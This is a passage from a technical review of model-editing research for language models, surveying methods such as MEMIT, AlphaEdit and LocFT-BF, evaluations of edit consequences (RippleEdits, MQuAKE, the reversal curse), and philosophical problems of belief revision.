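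MEMIT made these edits in one batch, but it held up less well in sequential editing. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied it to GPT-J one fact at a time, using 2,000 CounterFact records. The score on neighbouring subjects fell continuously, as it did with ROME. But MEMIT lost only about a third as many earlier edits as ROME, and it was less vulnerable to the single edits that can disable a model edited with ROME.

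### Keeping the change out of occupied directions

MEMIT weighs damage to old facts against success on new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to rule the damage out instead. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and look for its null space, the directions at right angles to every one of these keys. A projection matrix P removes everything else from the update, so PK₀ = 0 and

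(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The layer then gives the preserved keys the same values as before, however large Δ is. The complete update is

ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where K_p holds the keys of earlier edits and I is the identity matrix, which keeps the update small. Fang and colleagues describe this as MEMIT with one added line of code. AlphaEdit changes how the update reaches the weights, so the values that it writes still come from gradient descent.

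In the two-feature example, suppose that (3, 0) is a preserved key. P deletes the first feature and keeps the second, so the other building's value doesn't change. But the method can't edit a subject with the key (2, 0), because P deletes its only nonzero feature. Real keys also leave hardly any direction completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue, a measure of how much the preserved keys use it, is below 0.01. Preserved values can therefore change slightly.

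The AlphaEdit paper tested 2,000 sequential edits in batches of 100. In Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, AlphaEdit made the new answer more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases and 94.2% of paraphrases, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT. In GPT-J, MEMIT already succeeded in 98.6% of cases, and AlphaEdit's main gain was in preserving answers about neighbouring subjects, which rose from 63.6% to 75.5%. On six general language tasks, Llama 3 kept its original performance after 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, whereas its scores were approaching zero after 2,000 edits with the other methods.

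Even so, Llama 3's score on neighbouring subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. This drop is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the sampled keys and the output of the edited layer. The theorem doesn't cover a neighbour whose key has a component outside the sampled directions, and neighbours are the subjects most likely to share that component with the edited subject.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated these experiments with the published code in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They obtained nearly the same scores for success, paraphrases and neighbours, but not for the similarity between generated and reference text. For Llama 3 they measured 3.4, where Fang and colleagues had reported 32.4. Their score for the unedited model was also far lower, so the two groups may have computed the measure differently.

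They then made up to 10,000 edits, testing after every thousand. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and degraded after about 5,000. This may be because the formula prevents any effect on the original sample of facts but only penalises effects on earlier edits, which become more numerous with every batch. Large-scale editing also reduced the models' scores on reading comprehension and common-sense completion, and weakened their ability to refuse unsafe requests.

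AlphaEdit's advantage did not carry over evenly to newer model families either. Suresh and Hariharan trace this to assumptions about how a model arranges its layers and splits names into tokens. Phi-3, for example, fuses matrices that the original models keep separate. If the code uses the wrong token or matrix for the key, the projection protects the wrong directions.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

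ROME's success seemed to confirm that middle layers store facts. Meng and colleagues had tried ROME at different layers and found that edits carried over to paraphrases best when made in the middle layers, where causal tracing had shown the largest effects. But they compared averages over many facts. If tracing locates individual facts, a fact it places in layer 18 should be easier to edit there than in layer 6.

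In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and used ROME to edit each one separately at each of nine layers. For each fact and layer, they computed a tracing effect and a rewrite score. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back when the layer's states are restored. If noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001 and restoring the states raises it to 0.462, the effect is one half. The rewrite score is the rise in the target's probability after the edit, as a share of the largest possible rise.

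At layer 6, ROME's usual choice in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect increased this to 94.8%.

The second pair of figures is less striking than it looks, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of what the choice of layer explained was probably the failure at the last one. The more telling result is that ROME could edit layer 6 to change many facts that tracing placed in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Every layer adds its output to the same running state, so a strong enough addition at one layer may override what another contributes. If so, a successful edit is not evidence that the old fact was stored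 at the edited layer, or that the edit removed it.

Hase and colleagues also tried variants of the editing task to see whether the tracing effect would predict success in any of them. The relationship was strongest in a variant that copied the conditions of tracing, where the edit had to make the *correct* answer probable despite noise in the subject. The tracing effect was related to success in this variant, but always editing an early-to-middle layer would still have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

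### Scores that depended on giving away the answer

By 2024, most editing papers reported success rates near 100%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether an edited model would answer correctly when simply asked the question. They built QAEdit, a test set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering collections, and edited each model on the questions it had answered incorrectly. One question is whom the photographer Grete Stern married (Horacio Coppola).

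The usual evaluation helped the model in several ways. It used teacher forcing, which feeds the correct answer's earlier tokens to the model while it predicts the next one. A model that began with "Juan" would have that word replaced by "Horacio" and could then earn credit for "Coppola". The evaluation also cut the output to the length of the correct answer, which removed any later mistake, such as the name of another husband. It gave partial credit for matching tokens, and it used the question in exactly the same form as in the edit.

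Yang and colleagues instead gave the model ordinary instructions, let it write until it stopped, and had another language model judge the answer. The table shows the effect for single edits to a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. FT-M is a version of fine-tuning, while GRACE and WISE add separate memory modules to the model.

| Method | Success under the usual evaluation | Success when the model writes freely |
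|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 61.1% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% |

The average in the last column is 38.5%. Most of the drop came from the change of evaluation rather than the new questions, since the same change also cut scores sharply on zsRE and CounterFact. GRACE and WISE fell furthest because their models often gave the right answer and then added something false. In sequential editing, average success dropped to about 10% after only 1,000 edits.

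The stricter evaluation also changed the ranking of the six methods, which had looked almost equally good under the usual one. A simple form of fine-tuning now scored slightly higher than ROME on this model and test set, which was unexpected given fine-tuning's reputation.

### Fine-tuning on all the facts together

Researchers had already begun to repair fine-tuning by giving it better data. Editors normally trained on one question and answer per fact, and in 2024 Gangadhar and Stratos added more examples in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues focused on the order of training. They found that the code behind earlier comparisons trained on one fact until the model had memorised it, then moved on to the next and never returned, which they call depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, meaning that it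 makes several passes, or epochs, through the whole collection and takes only a small step for each fact.

The order matters because a gradient step on one fact also shifts the answers to others, so each new edit may damage earlier ones. Depth-first training does nothing to repair this damage. Training in epochs revisits each fact, and a damaged fact then produces a larger gradient because its prediction error has grown.

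Yang and colleagues made 1,000 zsRE edits, changing only the order and still using one fact per step. General ability is an average score on standard tests. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA.

| Model and method | Edited answers correct: depth-first | Breadth-first | Paraphrases correct: depth-first | Breadth-first | General ability: depth-first | Breadth-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FT-M | 75.3 | 99.7 | 67.2 | 91.8 | 28.3 | 39.3 |
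| Llama 3 8B, AdaLoRA | 3.8 | 90.5 | 3.3 | 69.7 | 44.8 | 49.9 |
| Mistral 7B, FT-M | 41.1 | 100 | 24.6 | 83.5 | 18.1 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, FT-M | 58.7 | 99.8 | 34.6 | 77.6 | 25.4 | 34.3 |

To measure the forgetting, the researchers divided the 1,000 facts into five groups. After depth-first training with FT-M, Llama 3 answered 96% of the last group correctly but only 51% of the first. After five epochs of breadth-first training, it answered at least 97% of every group correctly.

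Even with the new order, the implementation of bounded fine-tuning that earlier papers had used as a baseline still scored zero on Llama 3, because it trained only on the last token of each answer. If the answer was "Horacio Coppola", it did not train the model to begin with "Horacio".

General ability was still well below the unedited Llama 3's score of 57.3. Yang and colleagues attributed this to updating on one fact at a time, which makes the gradient vary greatly from step to step. Averaging the gradients of several facts in a mini-batch made training steadier and preserved much more of the model's ability, but the model did somewhat worse on paraphrases of the edited facts.

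Yang and colleagues then looked for the best place to train. In Llama 3 they tried 160 locations, five in each of 32 layers, and nearly all of them gave almost perfect success on the edited facts. This agrees with the finding that a fact can be changed without first locating it. Edits carried over best to paraphrases when training changed early layers, but general ability survived best when training changed later layers and when it changed just one feed-forward matrix. They gave priority to general ability. Numbering the layers from zero, they chose the second feed-forward matrix of layer 22 for Llama 3, the same matrix in layer 6 for Qwen, and the whole of layer 23 for Mistral.

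The resulting method, LocFT-BF, fine-tunes a chosen location in the model, using mini-batches over multiple epochs. The next table compares it with other editors after 3,000 zsRE edits, when the models write their answers freely. UltraEdit is another recent method for long series of edits.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: edits correct | General ability | Mistral 7B: edits correct | General ability | Qwen2.5 7B: edits correct | General ability |
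|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 57.3 | – | 44.8 | – | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 25.7 | 24.3 | 18.1 | 39.6 | 47.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 54.7 | 3.3 | 15.1 | 2.7 | 16.3 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 57.4 | 26.1 | 21.3 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 | 55.9 | 40.4 | 44.2 | 40.1 | 59.3 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 57.0 | 98.9 | 42.7 | 98.9 | 59.1 |

AlphaEdit's collapse on Mistral and Qwen fits the later finding that it transfers unevenly between model families. LocFT-BF does less well on paraphrases. After its edits, Llama 3 answered 75.8% of them correctly and Mistral 49.6%. On CounterFact, whose paraphrases begin with irrelevant text, Qwen answered only 11.8% correctly with LocFT-BF, against 40.9% with MEMIT. MEMIT trains with random text in front of its prompts, and Yang and colleagues report that LocFT-BF overtook it once they added random text to LocFT-BF's training prompts too.

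After 100,000 edits with LocFT-BF, Llama 3 and Qwen models still gave nearly all the new answers and kept their general abilities. The abilities of models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit declined sharply after more than 20,000 edits. In the largest experiment, a Qwen model with 72 billion weights received 100,000 edits. The edited model answered 99.8% of the edited questions and 57.6% of the paraphrases correctly, and its general ability score fell only from 64.8 to 62.5.

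Yang and colleagues call these edits sequential, but LocFT-BF, unlike AlphaEdit, returns to every fact in each epoch, so it needs the whole collection. For facts that arrive over time, they propose adding each one to the collection and fine-tuning again, or waiting until there are enough for a small batch. At their reported speed of 0.27 seconds per edit on Llama 3, training on 3,000 facts takes about 13 minutes. Adding one more fact takes about as long again if the training has to cover the full collection, whereas AlphaEdit needs around 12 seconds for an additional edit. Much of fine-tuning's advantage therefore depends on keeping a list of every edit and having time to train on it repeatedly.

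## Consequences that an edited fact fails to bring with it (2023 to 2026)

By 2025, editors could make a model give the target completion almost every time, and its answers to paraphrases often changed to match. These scores show little about whether the model uses the new fact to answer questions about something else. Hase and colleagues had tested small classifiers on single entailed statements in 2021, and from 2023 other groups built larger tests of the same kind. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a good edit partly as one that carries over to every question whose answer logically depends on the changed fact.

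### Six kinds of consequence

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced a test set called RippleEdits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and ask which other facts should change when it does. One of their edits gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Kind of test | What the edited model should do | Example |
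|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Apply rules about the relation | Carminowe has Prince as a sibling |
| Compositionality I | Combine the edit with a fact about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Reach the edit from another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Recognise the subject under another name | Prince Roger Nelson has Carminowe as a sibling |
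| Preservation | Keep other right answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Keep other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The first three kinds are entailed statements, and the last consists of local neutral ones.

The researchers counted only successful edits, and only questions for which the model could already supply the other facts needed. If an edit changed who someone's mother was, for instance, they checked that the model could name the new mother's children before asking about the person's siblings. A wrong answer therefore means that the model failed to combine the two facts.

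MEND, ROME and MEMIT had average scores of 38% to 66% on models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights. These averages are raised by subject aliasing, on which every method scored at least 86.8%. When MEMIT edited facts about popular subjects in GPT-2 XL, it averaged 49.6%, with 100% on aliases and on preservation but only 6.7% on logical generalization.

The next table gives the GPT-2 scores for the four harder kinds, in per cent, averaged over recent, random and popular facts.

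| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

Later papers disagree about which consequences are hardest. *ChainEdit* (2025), which uses logical rules to spread an edit, identifies logical generalization as the hardest, while *RIPPLECOT* (2024) identifies the two kinds of composition. In these figures, the hardest kind depends on the editor. MEND did worst on composition, and ROME and MEMIT did worst on logical generalization.

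The last column shows the opposite mistake. The model answered all these questions correctly before the edit but got more than 60% of them wrong afterwards, even though Prince having another brother implies nothing about his mother. This is unsurprising for ROME and MEMIT, since they write the new value to Prince's name regardless of what is asked about him.

The edits affected other answers, but often in the wrong way. Cohen and colleagues read 200 wrong answers that LLaMA (7 billion weights) gave after edits by ROME. Only 20.5% were the answer from before the edit. In 45% of cases the model declined to answer, with words like "unknown" or "a mystery", and in the remaining 34.5% it wrote something false or irrelevant.

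Edits to facts about popular subjects generalized especially poorly. With ROME on GPT-J, logical generalization was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because a popular subject has more facts connected to it.

The researchers got the best results by leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact before the question, introduced by the words "Imagine that". This beat ROME by more than 10 points on the 20-billion-weight model and by 29 points on LLaMA, though some of this lead may come from copying answers out of the edit's text. With the fact in its prompt, GPT-3 averaged between 77.7% and 90.3%, but on logical generalization it scored only 31.0% for popular subjects and 33.3% for recent facts, partly because it often declined to answer.

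### Chains of facts

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested longer chains of inference. They built each question in four steps:

1. Take two to four facts from the database Wikidata, each starting where the previous one ends. Andrew Stanton created WALL-E, Stanton works for Pixar, and Pixar has its headquarters in Emeryville.
2. Discard the chain if GPT-J can't recall every fact in it.
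3. Change one or more of the facts and follow the chain to its new end. One edit makes James Watt the creator of WALL-E. Watt's employer was the University of Glasgow, and a second edit moves the university's headquarters to Beijing.
4. Have ChatGPT write three versions of a question about the whole chain, here the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters.

The right answer changes from Emeryville to Beijing. A model passes if it answers any of the three versions correctly. The table gives percentages for GPT-J, where "fine-tuning" means training one layer with Zhu and colleagues' bound.

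| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chains with every fact recalled | Chained questions answered | The same, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After MEMIT's edits, GPT-J could state every individual fact in 91.3% of the chains but answered only 7.0% of the questions about them. GPT-J was a weak reasoner even before the edits, when it knew all the facts but answered only 40.5% of the questions. The fairest measure of the loss is therefore the fall from 40.5% to 7.0%, about five-sixths of the model's original accuracy.

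The way ROME and MEMIT store a fact may explain part of this. They attach the new value to the last token of the subject's name, but the question about WALL-E never mentions the University of Glasgow, so the edit about the university's headquarters may have no effect on the answer. Written reasoning should help, because the model writes down each intermediate answer, which puts the next name in the text. On a second set of 1,868 questions, based on real changes such as Rishi Sunak becoming prime minister, written reasoning raised MEND's score from 16.0% to 38.2%, not far below the unedited model's 46.8% on the old facts. With it, ROME and MEMIT still reached only 11.3% and 4.8%, even though both had made GPT-J recall every edited fact.

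Zhong and colleagues also proposed a method that keeps the edits in a list outside the model. The model breaks the question into smaller ones and first answers each without the list. A search program then finds the closest entry in the list, and the model corrects its answer if the two conflict. With this method, GPT-J correctly answered 38.9% of the invented chains and GPT-3.5 answered 52.1%. GPT-3.5 fell to 30.9% on the invented chains when the list held the edits for 3,000 questions, but it stayed above 85% on the real changes even with all of them in the list.

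All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date. The gap between recalling a fact and using it is harder to dismiss as outdated, because it appeared in models that could recall every fact in the chain.

### Learning "A is B" but not "B is A"

The simplest consequence of a statement is the same statement with its order reversed. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, which always put the name first for some celebrities and the description first for others. The training data also included other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences are reversible. The test questions used new wordings.

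| Order during training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50.0% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly.)

A model might have moved towards the right answer without reaching it, so the researchers also compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for the random one. The right name was slightly less probable in eleven of twelve runs across four model sizes, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Training the smallest model on 40,000 documents instead of about 3,600 did not help either.

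This seems to contradict the laws of probability, which link the two directions:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) · P(A) / P(B)

If training raises P(B | A) from 0.001 to 0.5 and barely changes P(A) and P(B), then by Bayes' rule P(A | B) should also rise about 500-fold. But a language model computes each probability in a separate run, P(B | A) from the text of A and P(A | B) from the text of B, instead of deriving one from the other. The loss on "A is B" includes only P(B | A), and no term in it requires the two probabilities to agree.

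The last-layer example from plain gradient descent shows how little needs to carry over. Suppose the text so far is "Daphne Barrington is the", with features h, and the next token in training is "director". One step changes the logit of any token t, in another context with features h′, by

Δz′ₜ = η eₜ (h·h′)

where eₜ is that token's prediction error in the training sentence. If the model gave "director" a probability of 0.01, its error is 0.99. The reverse question needs a higher logit for "Daphne". But "Daphne" was never the right next token at this point in the sentence, so if the model gave it a probability of 0.0001, its error is −0.0001. The effect on the reverse answer is about 10,000 times smaller than on "director" and, if the two contexts are similar, it goes the wrong way.

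Earlier layers also change, and they could in principle link the two directions. Berglund and colleagues tentatively suggest why they don't. The gradient may add information about the film to the model's representation of Daphne Barrington, because that helps to predict the film from her name. Adding her name to the representation of the film would help only with some future question, and the gradient is "myopic", meaning that it reflects only the present prediction.

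Tests on real celebrities gave similar results. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the researchers couldn't see GPT-4's training data, and its makers may have trained it to withhold information about private people.

The failure also depends on the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in text, where Llama scored 0%. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions while keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversals than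 standard models trained with the same amount of computation. Someone editing a fact can get the same benefit more simply by stating it in both directions, but the reversal is only one of the fact's many consequences.

### The same fact in the weights and in the prompt

GPT-3 can reverse a statement that is in its prompt. When Berglund and colleagues tested this, models of every size succeeded at least 96% of the time. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared learning from a prompt with learning from finetuning more systematically, by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same documents either in its prompt or as training data.

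On the celebrity reversals, the model scored close to 100% with the documents in its prompt and close to zero after fine-tuning. Guessing would have scored about 25%, since each question had four options. The fine-tuned model did worse because it chose names that had been answers during training, whatever the description.

The other tests used nonsense words so the model couldn't rely on prior knowledge. For example, given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", it had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning on the premises worked some of the time, possibly through word association, but putting them in the prompt worked much better.

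The gap was smaller in a set of 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories of animals and objects, where fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues think related sentences in the articles gave the model other ways to reach the answer.

One test in this set closely resembles the viper example. For certain categories, the articles stated only the larger category each belonged to, and the model had to infer the rest, as one infers that a viper has a brain because it is a vertebrate. This remained hard after fine-tuning, and putting the articles in the prompt barely helped. Prompting therefore does not always have an advantage, although the nonsense words may have made the task harder than it would be with real animals. The study tested only one model, released in 2024.

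Tests of PropMEND in the same year found a similar gap with real countries and relations. In *EVEDIT* (2024), however, prompting gave the best results for a few edits but got worse as the number grew. At 59 edits, it did worse than fine-tuning the model on questions and answers that the model had generated from the edits.

### Moving inferences from the prompt into the weights

If a model reasons better from its prompt, an editor can use the prompted model as a teacher. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) had already used this idea to edit facts, and its edited model matched the teacher on paraphrases but did slightly worse on neighbouring facts. Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023), in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, applied it to consequences. To teach a model about a new television series called *Dracula*, the procedure is:

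1. Give a model the definition, that *Dracula* is a horror drama, and have it write five continuations.
2. Run the teacher, a copy of the original model, on each continuation with the definition in front of it.
3. Run the student, the model to be edited, on the continuation alone.
4. Change the student's weights by gradient descent to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's.

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, averaged over the tokens that follow the name *Dracula*:

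L = average of D( P(next token | definition, text so far; teacher) ‖ P(next token | text so far; student) )

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of one wording. In this method, the student learns to match all the teacher's predicted probabilities, including those that the definition raises for words it doesn't contain. Where the definition doesn't change the teacher's predictions, the student already matches them when training starts, so the loss there is zero.

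In the test, the model has to choose words that follow easily from the definition, such as "scared" rather than "athletic" after "Dracula makes me". The table shows the percentage of correct choices for the new subject and for unrelated subjects.

| Method | GPT-Neo: new subject | GPT-Neo: others | GPT-2 XL: new subject | GPT-2 XL: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 34.1 | 34.1 | 32.9 | 32.9 |
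| Fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7 | 18.3 | 62.9 | 24.1 |
| MEND | 41.8 | 34.4 | – | – |
| Distillation, own continuations | 61.8 | 32.6 | 58.2 | 31.4 |
| Distillation, GPT-3.5's continuations | 65.9 | 32.5 | 65.3 | 28.7 |
| Definition in the prompt | 60.0 | 34.1 | 64.1 | 32.9 |

On this test, distillation matched putting the definition in the prompt. It did slightly better when GPT-3.5 wrote the continuations, perhaps because GPT-3.5 added information that the definition lacked. Fine-tuning on the definition did nearly as well on the new subject but harmed answers about other subjects much more. The test is easy by design, though, and Padmanabhan and colleagues report that updating the weights still worked less well overall than putting the information in the prompt.

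Another approach is to write out the consequences and train the model on them as ordinary text. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) aims for a model that accepts everything implied by the statements it already accepts, and no two statements that conflict. It starts from a statement and has the model generate others that follow from it or contradict it. For example, one consequence of the false claim that country music originated in the United Kingdom is that the UK is famous for country music.

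Lampinen and colleagues tested a closely related method, using a language model to rephrase and reverse each sentence and to infer what followed from each document combined with the others. Adding these inferences to the training data raised accuracy on the celebrity reversals from near zero to almost the level reached with the prompt. On syllogisms and the invented categories, fine-tuning with the added inferences often did better than the prompt, but the categories with only one known fact remained difficult. The quality of the inferences depends on the model that writes them, and any it misses are left out of the training data. In 2025, researchers took up training on thousands of documents that treat a fact as true, which spell out its consequences on a much larger scale.

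### Edits that work by shortcut

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, argue that the goal of editing is itself the problem. An editor looks for the smallest change to a model that makes it produce a chosen output. Similarly, people who attack image classifiers look for a tiny change to a picture that makes the classifier mislabel it, and they succeed by exploiting patterns unrelated to what the picture shows. Liu and colleagues suspected that edits work through similar shortcuts, and that the usual tests had missed this because they never include a question to which the chosen output would be the wrong answer.

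In their example, an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They gave the edited model the same prompt with "is not" in place of "is", so that answering "English" would contradict the edit. They also tested the reverse, using edits of the form "is not English". They tested nine locate-then-edit methods, with 2,000 edits each. The table shows how often the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model gave the target answer after MEMIT edits.

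| Dataset | Edited with "is", asked "is" | Edited with "is", asked "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |

A model that handled the denial correctly would score low in the second and fourth columns of figures. But on CounterFact, an edit denying that Darrieux's mother tongue is English would usually make the model say that it is English. The other eight methods, including AlphaEdit, gave broadly similar results.

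This probably happens because these methods change the model's state at the last token of "Darrieux". That token comes before "is" or "is not", so the change is the same in both sentences. Only later layers can take account of the word "not", and nothing in the edit makes them do so.

Liu and colleagues say that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but their figures for Wiki-Counterfact don't support this. On that dataset, Llama 3 gave the edit's target after "is not" in at most 8.2% of cases, although the edits themselves also succeeded less often. The paper's main tables leave out unedited models, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from editing rather than from a general weakness with negation.

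In a second test, which avoids negation, the researchers asked the edited model whether a full statement, such as "Darrieux's mother tongue is English", was true or false. After edits by MEMIT, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights completed 93.4% of the CounterFact prompts with the target but judged only 37.3% of the corresponding statements correctly. On MQuAKE the figures were 69.9% and 14.9%. Most methods showed a similar gap, though in a few cases where the edits had largely failed, the model judged statements better than it completed prompts. An edit can therefore change how a model completes a sentence without changing whether it labels the same statement true or false.

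These are the most recent scores of this kind, and they cover current editing methods on fairly recent open models. They don't cover plain fine-tuning, which changes how the model processes every token and might therefore teach it to respond to "not". Fine-tuning also aims to make a chosen output probable, but whether it leads to the same shortcuts depends on what else the training text contains. Liu and colleagues add that passing their tests would not prove that a model had understood the meaning of an edit.

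## Whether a language model has a belief to edit (2024 to 2026)

Every test of an edit's consequences assumes that we know what those consequences should be. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues question this assumption in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024). Peter Hase had led the 2021 study of the viper, and Thomas Hofweber is a philosopher. The group argues that editing a fact is belief revision, which philosophers have studied for decades without reaching agreement, so the open problems of belief revision also apply to model editing. They list twelve, which concern what an edit should achieve, how to test it, and whether a model has beliefs that an edit could change.

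### Two theories of how beliefs should change

The classical theory of belief revision is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from them, and it gives rules for revising the set when a new sentence arrives. Camargo (2026) explains the main rules informally in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*. The revised set must contain the new sentence, and everything in the set must follow from the old beliefs and the new sentence together. The set must be consistent unless the new sentence contradicts itself, and it must not depend on how the new sentence is worded. These rules roughly match the tests for main inputs, locality, entailed statements and paraphrases. However, they don't determine which old beliefs to give up. If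 a model believes that vipers are snakes and that no snake is a vertebrate, and then comes to accept that vipers are vertebrates, it must drop one of the first two beliefs, but logic alone doesn't settle which. AGM is also an idealization. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) describes belief bases, which need not contain all their own consequences, as a more practical alternative.

AGM treats belief as all or nothing, whereas Bayesian theories use credences, degrees of belief between 0 and 1 that obey the laws of probability. On learning a fact E, a Bayesian agent changes its credence in any other statement A to the credence it previously gave A on the supposition that E was true:

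P_new(A) = P_old(A | E)

This rule, called conditionalization, determines all the consequences of an edit at once if one knows the old credences. Hase and colleagues treat Bayesian updating as the gold standard because Bayesian agents can systematically outperform others in prediction games such as betting on future events. Not everyone would accept that standard. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that philosophers agree much more widely on how beliefs should fit together at one time than on how they should change.

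### Venom was not a neutral fact

By the Bayesian rule, one of the five viper sentences may be in the wrong category. In 2021, Hase and colleagues gave "A viper is venomous" as an example of a local neutral statement, which an edit about vertebrates should not change. The 2024 paper instead uses almost the same pair of claims to argue that someone who learns a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change their credence that it is venomous.

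Suppose that 10% of vertebrate species and 20% of invertebrate species are venomous (the numbers are invented). An agent at first gives the new animal a 20% chance of being a vertebrate, so its credence that the animal is venomous is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.18. Once the agent learns that the animal is a vertebrate, that credence should fall to 0.10, but an edit with perfect locality would leave it at 0.18.

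The two statements are still logically independent, which is all that the 2021 test required, but one can be evidence for the other. The test may still work for vipers, because a model with good separate evidence that they are venomous should keep that belief whatever it learns about their backbones. But a model that classifies vipers as invertebrates may also have little reliable information about their venom. In that case, its answer about venom should shift with the edit, and the earlier locality losses would penalize that shift.

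Replacing "leave it alone" with the correct credence would be difficult. Zoologists may reasonably disagree about how likely an unknown vertebrate is to be venomous, and people are often poor at judging uncertain quantities. If half the annotators answer 0.1 and the other half 0.7, the average of 0.4 matches no annotator's estimate.

### What an input and a target leave out

Several of the twelve problems arise because an edit request contains so little information. It is typically a pair such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London". A person who heard this claim would want to know who made it and what had happened. Seattle would no longer have the tower if someone had moved it, but still would if someone had built a copy in London. Since the pair gives no source, evidence or context, no one can say what the edited model should answer about Seattle. It is also unclear when a model should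 accept a change. Developers want to be able to correct it, but they may also want it to resist a user trying to remove its safeguards. The lack of context is mainly a problem with short input-output pairs, because gradient descent works just as well on a text that names its source and gives its evidence.

Even a fact from a reliable source can be consistent with many possible worlds. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They might both be American, both Canadian or both from a third country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which one that is. Denials generally cause the same difficulty. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there are many other places he or she might live. In a comment on *But is it really in Rome*, an online investigation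 of ROME, a reader similarly concluded that even someone with ideal editing powers would face an underspecified task.

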